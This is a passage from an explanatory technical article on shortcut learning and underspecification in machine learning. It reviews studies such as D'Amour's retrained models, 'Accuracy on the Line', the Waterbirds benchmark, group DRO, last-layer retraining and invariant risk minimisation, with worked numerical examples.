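| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

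Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the results as long as the pattern stayed the same, but borrowing another pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points compared with the original wording. The largest model handled paraphrases of the original pattern best, but its accuracy fell as much as the smallest model's when the pattern was borrowed. Using a larger model therefore did not remove the shortcut in this experiment.

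The grammatical pattern alone produced few correct answers in the random-word tests, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case. The neutral wording also left the models few alternatives to the pattern. If a person was born in one city and died in another, only the pattern showed which city the statement was about. The experiment shows that language models will learn a link between grammar and subject when the data contain a strong one, but it cannot show how often ordinary training data do.

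Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions by inserting them into fixed templates. They replaced words in the templates with synonyms and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar templates. When the models judged the sentiment of tweets, accuracy fell from 85% with familiar templates to 48% with unfamiliar ones for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. On inference pairs derived from SNLI, accuracy fell from 61% to 46% for OLMo-2-7B, from 44% to 21% for GPT-4o, and from 84% to 81% for Llama-4-Maverick.

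These gaps are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The researchers did not know exactly which combinations of template and example each model had seen, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered the example correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. Any model sensitive to wording would show a gap under this definition, whether or not grammar was the cause. Some of the tweet results may also rest on very few prompts, because all of Llama-4-Maverick's scores with familiar templates are multiples of one sixth.

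Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also found that adding a template from another kind of task made OLMo-2-7B refuse harmful requests less often in some cases and more often in others. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so their results do not show how much the most capable models of 2026 depend on such patterns.

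## Standard models retrained and retested: what a held-out score predicts

The 100 copies of BERT had nearly equal held-out scores but very unequal scores on HANS. D'Amour and colleagues' account of tied rules predicts this pattern. In a study released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022, they looked for it in image recognition, medicine and genetics, and found it in every field they tried. Other researchers compared hundreds of different models, instead of copies of one, and found that models with better held-out scores usually also perform better on new kinds of data. The two results are compatible, but they suggest different advice for a developer choosing a model.

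### One pipeline, fifty models

D'Amour and colleagues trained models with the same data, architecture and training method, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the models had practically equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them, which measure something the held-out score leaves out.

They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses altered or unfamiliar data, as HANS does. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the model's answer changes, as DeGrave's group did when they swapped the left-right markers on two X-rays.

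In the main image experiment of *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, pixelated and otherwise distorted copies of the ImageNet test images. The networks did equally well on the clean images, but their accuracy varied "by orders of magnitude more" on some of the distortions. Since the distorted sets use the same photographs, an unlucky choice of new images can't explain the difference.

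A network that coped well with one distortion did not necessarily cope well with another, so a developer who picked the best of the fifty on blurred images might get a poor one for pixelated images. Much more pretraining did not solve the problem. When the researchers changed the seed only during the fine-tuning of BiT-L, a network pretrained on 300 million images, the results varied in a similar way.

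The medical experiments used two research systems, one for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and one for recognising common skin conditions. When the researchers tested the retinal models on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, the AUC varied more between seeds than one would expect from the held-out scores. The skin models' overall accuracy was stable, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

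The skin result needs some caution. Trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs and may have made mistakes. Scores on small subgroups also vary more by chance. Suppose that retrained copies agree on 90% of images and that a coin toss decides whether each copy gets each of the others right. Their accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on a subgroup of 100, even if the seed had no particular effect on that subgroup.

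The seed affected how much models that predict sudden kidney injury from hospital records relied on signals about the hospital's operations rather than the patient's body. The pneumonia networks also used the hospital as a clue, but how much the kidney models relied on such clues depended on chance. The seed also affected how strongly language models built on BERT associated occupations with gender, and how well predictions of disease from genetic data carried over to other populations.

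### Why the spread matters more than the drop

Accuracy can fall on a stress test for several reasons. A heavily blurred photograph contains less information, so even an ideal model would make more mistakes on it. In a structural conflict, such as the 95% version of the cow example, every model trained by the same pipeline should fail in about the same way. When models from identical pipelines score almost the same on the held-out test but differ widely on the stress test, neither reason explains the difference, and it is the sign of underspecification.

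An average score can hide differences between retrained copies of a model. Suppose that shape and background both predict the animal perfectly in training, and that a developer trains ten copies, five of which learn shape and five background. All ten score 100% on held-out photographs. On photographs with random backgrounds, the five that learned shape still score 100%, while the others score 50%. No copy scores near the 75% average, which would suggest a moderately unreliable model.

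Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence against it. All 100 copies of BERT failed in the same way on passive sentences, and extra training examples fixed the failure with no loss in performance. The seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in a pipeline, and changing the architecture or the pretraining data might reveal differences that changing the seed does not.

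### ImageNet rebuilt

If a held-out score predicted nothing about performance on new data, ten years of competition on the same benchmarks might have achieved very little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by collecting new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and running a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10.

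Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and improvements on the old test corresponded to even larger improvements on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had overfitted the old test sets by using them for years to choose between designs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that newer models had had more time to benefit from such overfitting, so they should have lost the most accuracy on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not cope with the difference.

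According to the textbook, continuing to improve on the old test was apparently the best way to do well on the new one. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, but much weaker evidence about whether models relied on shortcuts. The new photographs were collected by nearly the same procedure, so a shortcut that worked on the old ones, such as recognizing cows by the grass they stand on, would presumably still work.

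### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models, including modern neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. For each model they plotted accuracy on a held-out test against accuracy on a test whose data differed from the training data. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line.

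The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. The researchers converted each accuracy to the corresponding z and fitted

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset

With an invented slope of 1 and offset of −0.4, models with held-out accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would score 67%, 81% and 89% on the shifted test. The second model beats the first by 10 points on the held-out test and by 14 on the shifted test. The gap between the two tests shrinks from 13 points to 9 and then to 6 as accuracy rises. Recht's group had also found that gains were larger on the new tests than on the original ones.

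The R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for. FMoW is a collection of satellite images. Its shifted test uses images from later years and counts only the region where the model scores lowest. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and its shifted test uses photographs from new camera locations.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
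|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training longer, adding data of the same kind or changing the size of a network moved a model along the line but rarely off it. This regularity is much more precise than theory had suggested. The inequality given earlier, for example, would allow models with equal held-out scores to have almost any score after a large shift.

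Pretraining sometimes changed the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the new one. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, while on iWildCam they followed a different one. Miller and colleagues also used ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without any fine-tuning, so that neither the original test nor the rebuilt one had an advantage. The gap between the two tests shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that part of the original drop came from learning patterns peculiar to CIFAR-10, and part from the rebuilt test being harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both.

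### Why there is a line, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model, in which each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions and a classifier is a flat boundary between two clouds. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(m), where m is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. This move hardly affects accuracy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any boundary chosen beforehand. The new accuracy is therefore close to Φ(αm/γ), whatever method produced the boundary. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%.

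The explanation holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. A change in a shortcut breaks this condition because it alters the feature that some models rely on. In the 95% version of the cow example, suppose a model follows the background with probability p and the shape otherwise. Its accuracy is 90 + 5p per cent on the held-out test and 90 − 40p per cent on photographs with random backgrounds. As p rises, each point gained on the held-out test comes with a loss of eight points on the shifted one, so the line slopes downwards.

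Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that incorrect labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce a downward slope. A model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right answer, and these may do little harm until the data change. They prove this for a linear classifier by giving conditions under which its error on shifted data must be large. Shortcuts can make the problem worse when models rely on them instead of the more complicated features they ought to use.

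When different rules score equally well on held-out data, a plot of models' held-out accuracy against their accuracy on data from a new source shows a vertical streak instead of a line. Miller and colleagues found something close to this in Camelyon17, a collection of small image patches of breast tissue, where the task is to detect tumours. The patches come from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so it came partly from differences between designs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help restore the line. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

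Some of that variation may come from the test set. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model that misclassifies one patch with an unfamiliar stain may misclassify thousands, and even a large test set may contain few independent examples. When the researchers simulated this with near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, near-duplicates in the test set increased the variation much more than those in the training set.

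The pattern was also weaker when the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, with an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels that natural images have. The cloud model predicts this, because it produces a line when the shift stretches the clouds evenly but may not when it changes their shape. But a developer can't yet use the theory to predict from a description of a new hospital or camera whether its results will follow a line.

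### Tests that leave the shortcut useful

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the many upward-sloping lines come from the choice of tests. Some researchers had taken these lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. On many robustness benchmarks, ordinary training gets the best accuracy on shifted data, even compared with methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this to shifts that don't change the misleading correlations in a way that harms models relying on them. For example, a test with new cameras but the same animals on the same backgrounds cannot penalise a model for using the background.

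A second paper from 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, finds a related problem inside the shifted tests. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for groups of examples on which the line does not hold. An average over the whole test can conceal such groups. In an invented example where 80% of the shifted photographs have the usual backgrounds and 20% have swapped ones, the average could conceal a failure on the swapped ones.

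| Model | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Whole shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Newer | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Newest | 95% | 45% | 85% |

The overall score rises with each model while accuracy on swapped backgrounds falls. In this example, the overall score would fall with each model only if swapped backgrounds made up more than half of the test.

A program that searches thousands of images for exceptions to a pattern will always find some, so finding such groups proves little by itself. The groups also made sense as categories, which is stronger evidence because chance exceptions would be unlikely to do so.

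These criticisms make it hard to use a rising line as proof that a model has avoided shortcuts, but they do not show how often shortcuts cause harm in use. Real users encounter new camera locations and later satellite images, and a developer who expects only such changes has good reason to care about the line. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen said he was concerned about critical situations, in which people too readily assume that standard training on very large datasets will be accurate enough. A benchmark for those situations has to include the change that would cause harm.

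### Choosing between models

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that developers cannot use held-out accuracy to choose a model for data unlike the training data without further assumptions, because models with the same score can give opposite answers to inputs that never occur in training.

They measure this freedom by the share of a model family's possible settings that have low training error and low held-out error but make different predictions on shifted data. Their formal definition requires any two of the chosen models to disagree on nearly every shifted input. Taken literally, no three models can meet this requirement on the yes-or-no tasks they discuss, because at least two of them must agree on each input. The argument against selecting models by held-out score still holds, since it needs only two models.

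Teney and colleagues also produce such models deliberately. They train several networks together and penalise any two that respond to the same changes in an image. To do this, they calculate how sensitive each network's answer is to each part of the input, then penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of sensitivities, which is zero when the lists are at right angles. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural images, because otherwise the networks could differ only in ways that have no practical effect. Three networks trained this way to answer questions about photographs agreed on most training and held-out questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

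Some of the networks did better on shifted data than networks trained the ordinary way, but identifying them still required labelled shifted examples or knowledge of the task. A general preference such as "use shape" would not be enough, because colour or texture may be the right feature for reading traffic signs or outlining tissue in a medical image.

This agrees with Miller and colleagues more than it first appears, because they recommend choosing the model with the best held-out score only if the line holds for the expected shifts. That condition is a further assumption of the kind Teney's group requires. A developer can check it by testing a varied set of models on some labelled shifted data, and can then reasonably assume that the line also holds for similar shifts.

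Even where the line holds, it does little to predict which of two models with almost equal held-out scores will do better on the shifted test. Suppose that shifted accuracy averages 12 points below held-out accuracy, and that individual models deviate from this with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a varied collection whose held-out scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the line accounts for 94% of the variation in shifted scores. Among retrained copies whose held-out scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it accounts for about 0.25%. A model that leads by 15 points on the held-out test will almost certainly do better on the shifted one, but a copy that leads by 0.1 points has only a 51% chance of doing so.

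Miller and colleagues compared models with very different held-out scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal ones, so in this example each comparison would give the result that group reported. ImageNet-C seems to show both effects. Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on distorted images was more regular for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, and the fifty retrained networks diverged on ImageNet-C.

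When held-out scores can't distinguish between candidate models, a developer can sometimes add a requirement without making predictions worse. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 prostate-cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect that, if everything else about a patient stays the same, a worse cancer stage never raises the chance of survival. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, both trained on the same data, broke this rule in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which findings should move the prediction in only one direction, then built the answers into the training of the decision-tree model. Its predictive performance did not suffer, so the original pipeline could have produced a model that behaved as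 the doctors expected.

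## Waterbirds: attempts to make a network use the bird and not the background

Vallon's group could build doctors' expectations into a model because each medical finding had its own column in the data. A photograph has no column for the bird, so making a network use the bird and ignore the background requires another method. Researchers often compare such methods on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019).

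### Four groups of birds

The task is to decide whether a picture shows a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind have the background one would expect:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
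| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classified birds by background alone would be right on 95% of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so even the combinations that are rare in training have enough images for a reliable score. To calculate average accuracy, the researchers weight the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set.

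Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly and had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. Errors on the rare groups barely lower the average because those groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network that got 40% of them wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

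### Why the background wins

The background is useful evidence in these data, as the hospital was in the pneumonia data. Among the training images with land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, so a network with the lowest possible loss would classify a bird with an ambiguous outline as a landbird whenever it appeared in a forest. For birds that are hard to identify, minimizing the loss therefore conflicts with the goal of using only the bird.

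Most of the birds are easy to identify, however, and networks often rely on a simple cue even when a harder one predicts the label just as well. Researchers call this simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as accurately as possible. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie above zero on some measurement and all the negative ones lie below, while two classes that alternate in seven bands need six.

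In one experiment, each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photograph with one from another image had almost no effect on their outputs, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs could be learned on their own, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying them without the digits.

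In another experiment, the simple cue could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of the more complex cues could predict it perfectly. Small networks still relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples from the training distribution. When the researchers removed that cue, networks of the same sizes reached 100%. Simplicity bias had lowered the networks' accuracy by about five points by keeping them from using the complex cues, which a flawless search would have found.

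These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that misleading cues in real data tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier researchers used such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias precisely and show that networks with one hidden layer have it.

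Learning an easy cue also weakens the training signal for a harder one. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the network's score in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. If 95 of 100 images have matching backgrounds and the network starts by giving each answer 50%, the total push towards a feature that identifies the bird perfectly is 100 × 0.5, or 50. Once the network follows the background with 95% confidence, the push is 95 × 0.05 from the matching images plus 5 × 0.95 from the others, or 9.5. Half of that comes from five images, which a large network can fit by memorising them. The network trained by Sagawa and colleagues probably memorised its mismatched images too, because it classified all 240 of them correctly in training but did badly on new ones.

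### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which waterbirds on land count for very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ))

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups. The algorithm gives each group g a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Each time it draws an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the network to lower the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight. If η is 0.1 and one group's loss stays one unit above another's, the first group's weight will be 2.7 times the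 other's after ten draws from each, and 7.4 times after twenty.

Concentrating training on the group with the highest loss did not work well at first, because the network could memorise every training image. It then had almost no loss in any group, so no group was left to concentrate on. The researchers prevented memorisation by penalising large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual.

| Training method | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | Average, test images |
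|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |

The strong penalty made ordinary training much worse for the weakest group. The network could no longer fit every image, and fitting the rare combinations poorly raised the average loss the least.

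Even with the penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they chose. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell to 93.7%.

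After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Drawing equally often from all four groups gave 88.0%, so most of the gain on Waterbirds did not require the new algorithm. On MultiNLI, where the misleading cue was a negation word, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

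Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but not for new images. Someone must therefore suspect that the background is misleading and label it in thousands of images. Approximate labels may be enough. The researchers also tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. They replaced the gender labels with labels for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training.

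### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this may be unnecessary, because ordinary training had already taught the network to recognise the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

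| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had no mismatched birds in its training data, and the background usually misled it when one appeared in the test. Yet against grey it identified birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds. The scores with backgrounds should be read with some caution, because the network in the last row, which was trained without backgrounds, still fell to 75.2%. Unfamiliar scenery can therefore lower accuracy even without a misleading correlation.

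These networks may have learned about birds from ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah's group. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. But a simple classifier trained on their internal features could accurately identify the lower half when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. The classifier was much less accurate on photographs of cars and trucks, unless at least 1% of the training images had mismatched halves. Shah and colleagues had shown which cue determined the output, and this experiment shows that the network may also have encoded the other cue.

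Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the network's earlier layers, which extract features, and replaced the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those features. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. They did this ten times with different balanced sets and averaged the weights. They also penalised non-zero weights so that the new layer would drop unnecessary features.

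Balanced data would have corrected the small tank network in the same way. If tanks and empty woods had been equally common in sunshine and under cloud, the weather would not have helped predict the label, and training would have left its weight at zero.

On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. This is slightly above the 91.4% reported for group DRO, but Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network was better than Sagawa's to begin with. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average gives most of the weight to birds on matching backgrounds, where the background helps. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

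A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers provide. When the researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on restyled photographs, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on such images. They also measured a shape bias of 20.5% in the network that Geirhos's group had trained on both restyled and ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its good accuracy on ImageNet therefore does not show that a network can do equally well while relying mainly on shape.

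Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, changed a network's behaviour without retraining it. They split its internal activations into a small number of patterns, such as one for sea and one for birds. For each image the network had misclassified, they calculated how the activations would have to change to make the right answer more likely. If correcting missed waterbirds usually meant adding the sea pattern, and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds meant removing it, they treated that pattern as a misleading cue. Suppressing such patterns raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The method needs correct labels for some of the network's mistakes, but not labels for the backgrounds.

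### Looking for a rule that suits every source

Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on coloured digits, does not require anyone to name the misleading cue either, but it needs training examples divided by source. In its practical form, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the loss on source e, f is the network's score, and w is a number that multiplies every score. The derivative is zero when scaling the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss on that source. The penalty is therefore zero only if this is true for every source, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

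For example, with the coloured digits, shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in both training sets, so the score that gives the lowest loss for shape is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, in both. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one set and 90% of the other, so its best scores are 1.39 and 2.20. A network that uses colour must use one score for both sets, and if the sets are equally large the best one is 1.73. Its total loss is then 0.85, compared with 1.12 for a network that uses shape, so ordinary training favours colour. The penalty for using 1.73 in both sets is only 0.015 before multiplying by λ, so λ must exceed about 19 for shape to have the lower total of loss and penalty. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a λ of about 91,000, chosen from 50 random combinations of settings.

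The resulting network did much better than an ordinary one when the colours were reversed, but the method works only if the training sets differ in how often colour agrees with the label. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sets, the score of 1.73 would suit both, and the penalty would not discourage it.

Later researchers had trouble repeating the success on similar tasks. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, with either of two ways of dividing the images into sources. A network trained on grey images solved the same task perfectly. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the practical form of the method failed most clearly on variants in which colour was the reliable cue and shape the misleading one.

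### Training classifiers to disagree

A developer could also let training find several rules that fit the labels, then choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a network that has two or more final layers, called heads, each giving its own answer. All the heads must predict the training labels correctly, but the method also penalises heads whose answers are related on unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model.

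The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers A and B:

I(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of answers, and p is how often they occur on the unlabelled images. Suppose these images contain all four combinations of bird and background equally often. If one head follows the bird and the other the background, each pair of answers occurs 25% of the time and the mutual information is zero. If both heads follow the background, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, which is why the researchers did not simply reward disagreement. Two such heads would still be using the same feature. The full loss is

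Σ (label loss) + λ₁ · Σ (mutual information) + λ₂ · Σ (balance penalty)

where the balance penalty stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same answer.

The developer then has to choose a head. A person labels a few of the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The researchers usually used 16 labels, though a single label was enough in some experiments.

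They tested the method on a harder version of Waterbirds, with every mismatched training image removed. It scored 82.4% in the worst group. Combining two independently trained networks gave 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two with the same kind of labels gave 36.0%. Both networks had probably learned to use the background, so neither offered a good rule to choose. An earlier method from Teney's group for making models rely on different features scored 33.4%.

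On the original Waterbirds, the method reached 85.6%, slightly below group DRO and training a new last layer. On CelebA it reached only 55.0%, while the simpler Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong, reached 81.1%. The method did better on Camelyon17, the tumour images on which equally good models had performed differently at a new hospital. It used 600,030 unlabelled images, none from the hospitals that supplied the labelled training data, and scored 90.4% on the shifted test. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

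### The same photographs with another task

Yudkowsky imagines developers who want a cloudy-day detector and get a tank detector. Developers using the version of Waterbirds without mismatched images would have the same problem. A method that used only those photographs and their division into two classes would produce the same classifier whether people wanted it to recognise birds or backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to identify the background, with the bird as the misleading cue, and got results similar to those for birds.

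A remedy that works therefore has to add information about the intended concept that the original images and labels lacked. Group DRO adds a record of each image's background and the decision that all four groups matter. Training a new last layer adds a balanced set of images, and invariant risk minimisation adds the division of the data into sources. With disagreeing heads, the unlabelled images show that birds and backgrounds can vary separately, and a few labels then show whether people mean the bird or the background. In the original Waterbirds, the 240 mismatched images already contain some of this information, but ordinary training gives them too little weight.

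Developers can also supply the information without noticing when they choose a method's settings. Just Train Twice does not use group labels during training, but its 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from settings chosen to maximize that accuracy on validation images with group labels. Lee and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% for the same method when its settings were chosen for average accuracy. The same change lowered the disagreeing heads' accuracy much less, from 85.6% to 81.0%.

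### Independent comparisons

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz also examined the choice of settings in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compared special methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. Each collection came from several sources, and the networks had to classify images from a source missing from their training data. When every method got the same careful search for settings, ordinary training did about as well as the best of the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

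This result doesn't contradict the large gains on Waterbirds. The misleading cue may still be useful in data from a new source, as Salaudeen's group later pointed out, in which case suppressing it helps little. The Waterbirds methods also received information about the exact cue that the test would change. Delzer and Bender list several other comparisons with mixed results, including some in which ordinary training matched or beat the special methods.

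Delzer and Bender's 2026 study made the conditions more like those in medicine. It used small training sets with a very strong misleading correlation and kept that correlation in the validation set, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the groups in theirs. Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a program that clusters maps of the image regions a network relies on. The program had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, and labeling the groups by hand is often impractical.

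Methods based on explanations of a network's decisions generally did better in this study than group DRO or retraining the last layer. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It changes an image just enough to reverse the network's answer, then adds the changed image to the training data. If only the background changed, the bird's label should stay the same, and training on the image teaches the network not to rely on the background. This method needs no group labels, but something outside the network has to judge whether the change altered the correct label.

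These group labels don't protect against a cue that nobody has thought of. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that, however the population is divided into groups, there is at least one group that group DRO could harm if it is left out. Unless ordinary training was already as good as possible for the worst of the remaining groups, some solution that group DRO could return is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. This does not mean that every omitted group suffers, but group DRO gives no direct control over what happens to an omitted group.

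The groups that matter can also change after a developer has recorded them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and earlier infections changed which patients doctors needed to distinguish. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore tested methods without using any group labels, even to choose settings. On GRACE, an international register of patients with acute heart disease, ordinary training reached 93.3% in the worst group. Invariant risk minimisation reached 89.9%, and Just Train Twice also did substantially worse than ordinary training. Their own method, which makes a small correction where the network gives the right answer a low probability, improved on ordinary training by 0.9 points on GRACE and by 6.1 points on intensive-care records.

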